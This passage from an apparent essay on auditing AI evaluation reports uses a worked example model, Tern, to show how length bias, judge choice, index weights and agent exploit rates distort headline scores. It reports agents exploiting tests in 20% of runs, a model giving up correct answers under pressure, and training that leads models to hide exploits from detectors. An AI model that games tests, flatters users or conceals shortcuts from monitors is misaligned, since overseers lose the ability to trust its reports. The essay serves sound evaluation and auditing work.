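| **Headline index** | **59.5** | **61.5** |
| Component: length-controlled win rate | 45% | 46% |
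| Component: agent tasks, exploits counted as failures | 46% | 50% |
| Component: maths | 65% | 81% |
| Component: correct answers kept after a false claim | 82% | 69% |
| Raw win rate | 45% | 60% |
| Win rate with human raters, 300 prompts | 46% ± 6 | 51% ± 6 |
| Mean answer length | 250 words | 500 words |
| Answers with headings or bullet points | 22% | 71% |
| Exploited runs | 6 of 300 (2%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
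| Failed runs with an exploit attempt | 3 of 300 (1%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Agent score, exploited runs dropped | 46.9% | 62.5% |
| Agent score, exploits counted as successes | 48% | 70% |

The remaining disclosures fit into a few lines:

- Correction: the AlpacaEval regression, with θ = −0.16, φ = 0.67 and s = 200 words for the released model.
- Judge: the March version of a model that also scored Tern's answers during training.
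- Variants: 12, of which the developer chose the one with the highest index. That variant scored 62.3 when chosen and 61.5 on fresh questions, and the table gives the fresh results. A typical variant wrote 400 words per answer.
- Transcripts: 30 agent runs, drawn at random in equal numbers from clean passes, exploited passes and failures, and 20 prompts with both models' answers.

The headline is true, and the improvement in maths is real. Tern also completes slightly more agent tasks properly than before. But it exploits tests ten times as often, abandons more correct answers under pressure and writes twice as much.

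The judge's entry changes how a reader should interpret the raw win rate, because Tern trained against this judge. The judge's verdicts show a gain of 15 points, while human ratings show a gain of five, which could be chance. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect the judge's preferences.

The weights show how much the headline depends on the developer's priorities. If sycophancy has weight w and the other three components share the rest equally, the index changes by 7 − 20w points. It rises by two points at the developer's weight of 25% but would fall at any weight above 35%. The index would have risen from 60.0 to 66.5 if exploits had counted as successes, so the developer deserves credit for choosing the stricter scoring rule.

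A fair launch post could still lead with the index, but it would need one more sentence: "Answers are twice as long, and the agent exploited the test in 20% of runs, up from 2%."

### Reviewing a report that gives only a corrected score

Suppose Tern's developer had published only "a length-controlled win rate of 46%, up from 45%". A reviewer could proceed as follows.

1. Establish what the sentence means. Ask which judge, baseline and prompts the developer used, and whether "up from 45%" refers to the checkpoint before reinforcement learning or to the company's last release.
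2. Request both models' saved answers and the judge's verdict on each. If the developer refuses, ask for the raw win rates and average lengths. AlpacaEval's own leaderboard lists both, so they should cost nothing to supply.
3. Count words, headings and truncated answers in the saved files. This needs no judge and no statistical model.
4. Average the verdicts to get the raw win rate, then rerun the correction. For Tern, logistic(−0.16) gives 46%. On a prompt where its answer is 250 words longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.67 × tanh(250 / 200), or 0.57, and logistic(−0.16 + 0.57) gives 60%.
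5. Look at the comparisons in which the two answers have similar lengths. If there are only a handful, the corrected score is an extrapolation.
6. Give a random sample of the answers to a second judge and to people, without telling them which model wrote which.
7. If the report also covers agents, ask for the number of exploited runs, the detector's rules and a random sample of transcripts.

Sometimes a reviewer can calculate a missing figure without the developer's help. If a report gives an agent's score under two scoring rules, the exploit rate follows:

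exploit rate = 1 − (score with exploits as failures / score with exploited runs dropped)

For Tern, this is 1 − 50 / 62.5, or 20%. The formula works only if both scores come from the same runs and the developer dropped exploited passes but kept failed attempts.

If an index's weights are known, a reviewer can also calculate the change in a component that the developer didn't report. Suppose the post had mentioned Tern's gains of 1, 4 and 16 points but omitted sycophancy. The index weights its four components equally and rose by 2.0 points, so the four changes must add up to four times that, or 8. The three reported gains total 21, so the sycophancy score must have fallen by 13. If the developer rounds the index to whole points, this result could be off by as much as four points.

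Readers can't do this calculation from a corrected win rate alone. A corrected score of 46% could come from a raw score of 30%, 46% or 60%, depending on how long the answers are and how the judge responds to their length. If the model has been released, a reviewer can run it on the public prompts and measure its current answers, but other information will still be missing.

| Missing item | Best substitute | What stays unknown |
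|---|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint | An earlier release or a sibling model | How much of the change came from reinforcement learning |
| Deleted transcripts | New runs on the same tasks | How many exploits the published score contained |
| A judge version that its maker has withdrawn | Regrading saved answers with a current judge | What the old judge would have made of new answers |
| Unpublished variants | Records kept by a site that hosted the tests | How much luck and selection added |
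| Honest attempts at exploited tasks | New runs with the loophole closed | Whether the agent would have passed in the original runs |

Hosted models add another difficulty because the company may change the weights, system prompt or filters without changing the product name. When such details are unavailable, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "a narrower claim, not reconstructed precision". Here the reviewer might point out the incomplete reporting without alleging concealment: "The report supports a one-point gain at equal length. It doesn't show how the length of the answers changed."

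### Objections

The most common complaint is about the work involved, and some of the eight items take much more work than others. A developer that has computed a corrected score already has the raw one, and a short script can count words and headings. Human ratings take much more time. At three minutes per response, rating two models on 300 prompts takes 30 hours, and reading long agent transcripts may take longer.

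Better tools are reducing this work. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes an open-source tool called Inspect Scout and a method, developed with Britain's AISI and others, for building automated transcript reviewers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches individual benchmark tasks for hidden requirements and weak grading. People still need to check what these tools find. A small team that can't do everything should start with raw scores, answer lengths and exploit counts.

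Companies may also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. But most of the items describe behaviour that any customer could measure after release, and none requires revealing the training data, the model's weights or the reward formula. The judge's role in training and the number of variants are harder cases because they give competitors some idea of how the company works. For the judge, a developer could say that it "belongs to the same family as the training judge" without naming the training judge.

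An outside evaluator could inspect more sensitive records in confidence and publish a conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful. The eight items would give those evaluators specific things to check. Secrecy is harder to justify when a company advertises the result. A company that can't disclose anything about an internal benchmark can leave it out of the launch post.

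Publishing transcripts can leak the test. A transcript may contain the question, the answer and a working exploit, all of which could end up in another model's training data. Totals and rates don't carry this risk. To limit leakage, a developer can draw the public sample of transcripts from tasks it is about to retire and show the rest to a reviewer in confidence. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of questions, for comparison over time, with new hidden ones. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. Hidden tests are harder for outsiders to audit, so the organisation that holds them needs to publish how it chose and checked the questions.

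Eight disclosures may be too many for anyone to read. According to Amironesei and Dunietz, one trade-off developers have to manage is between informative and comprehensible documentation. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes concise summaries, and Reuel and colleagues present the same data differently to researchers and policymakers. Tern's report could put the headline and the worst drift in the launch post, the table on the next page, and transcripts and coefficients in an appendix. The developer should define "worst" in its dated plan. Otherwise, it could report the increased use of bullet points in the launch post and leave the exploits for the appendix.

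The most serious objection is that developers will optimise whatever they have to disclose. If reports must give the average answer length, a company might train its model to write 250 words of dense filler. If reports must give the exploit rate, training may produce exploits that the detector misses, much as Google's accidental penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A total score out of eight could also be gamed, since a report could score seven while omitting the most important figure.

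Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least some of the disclosed measurements out of both the training reward and the rule for choosing a version. But they may reasonably want to train against sycophancy or refuse to release a model that exploits tests. They then need a second measurement that wasn't used in training or in choosing the version, such as hidden tests for exploits or conversations that an outside reviewer writes after training ends. If the published measure improves and the second one doesn't, the developer has probably trained the model to do well on the published measure specifically.
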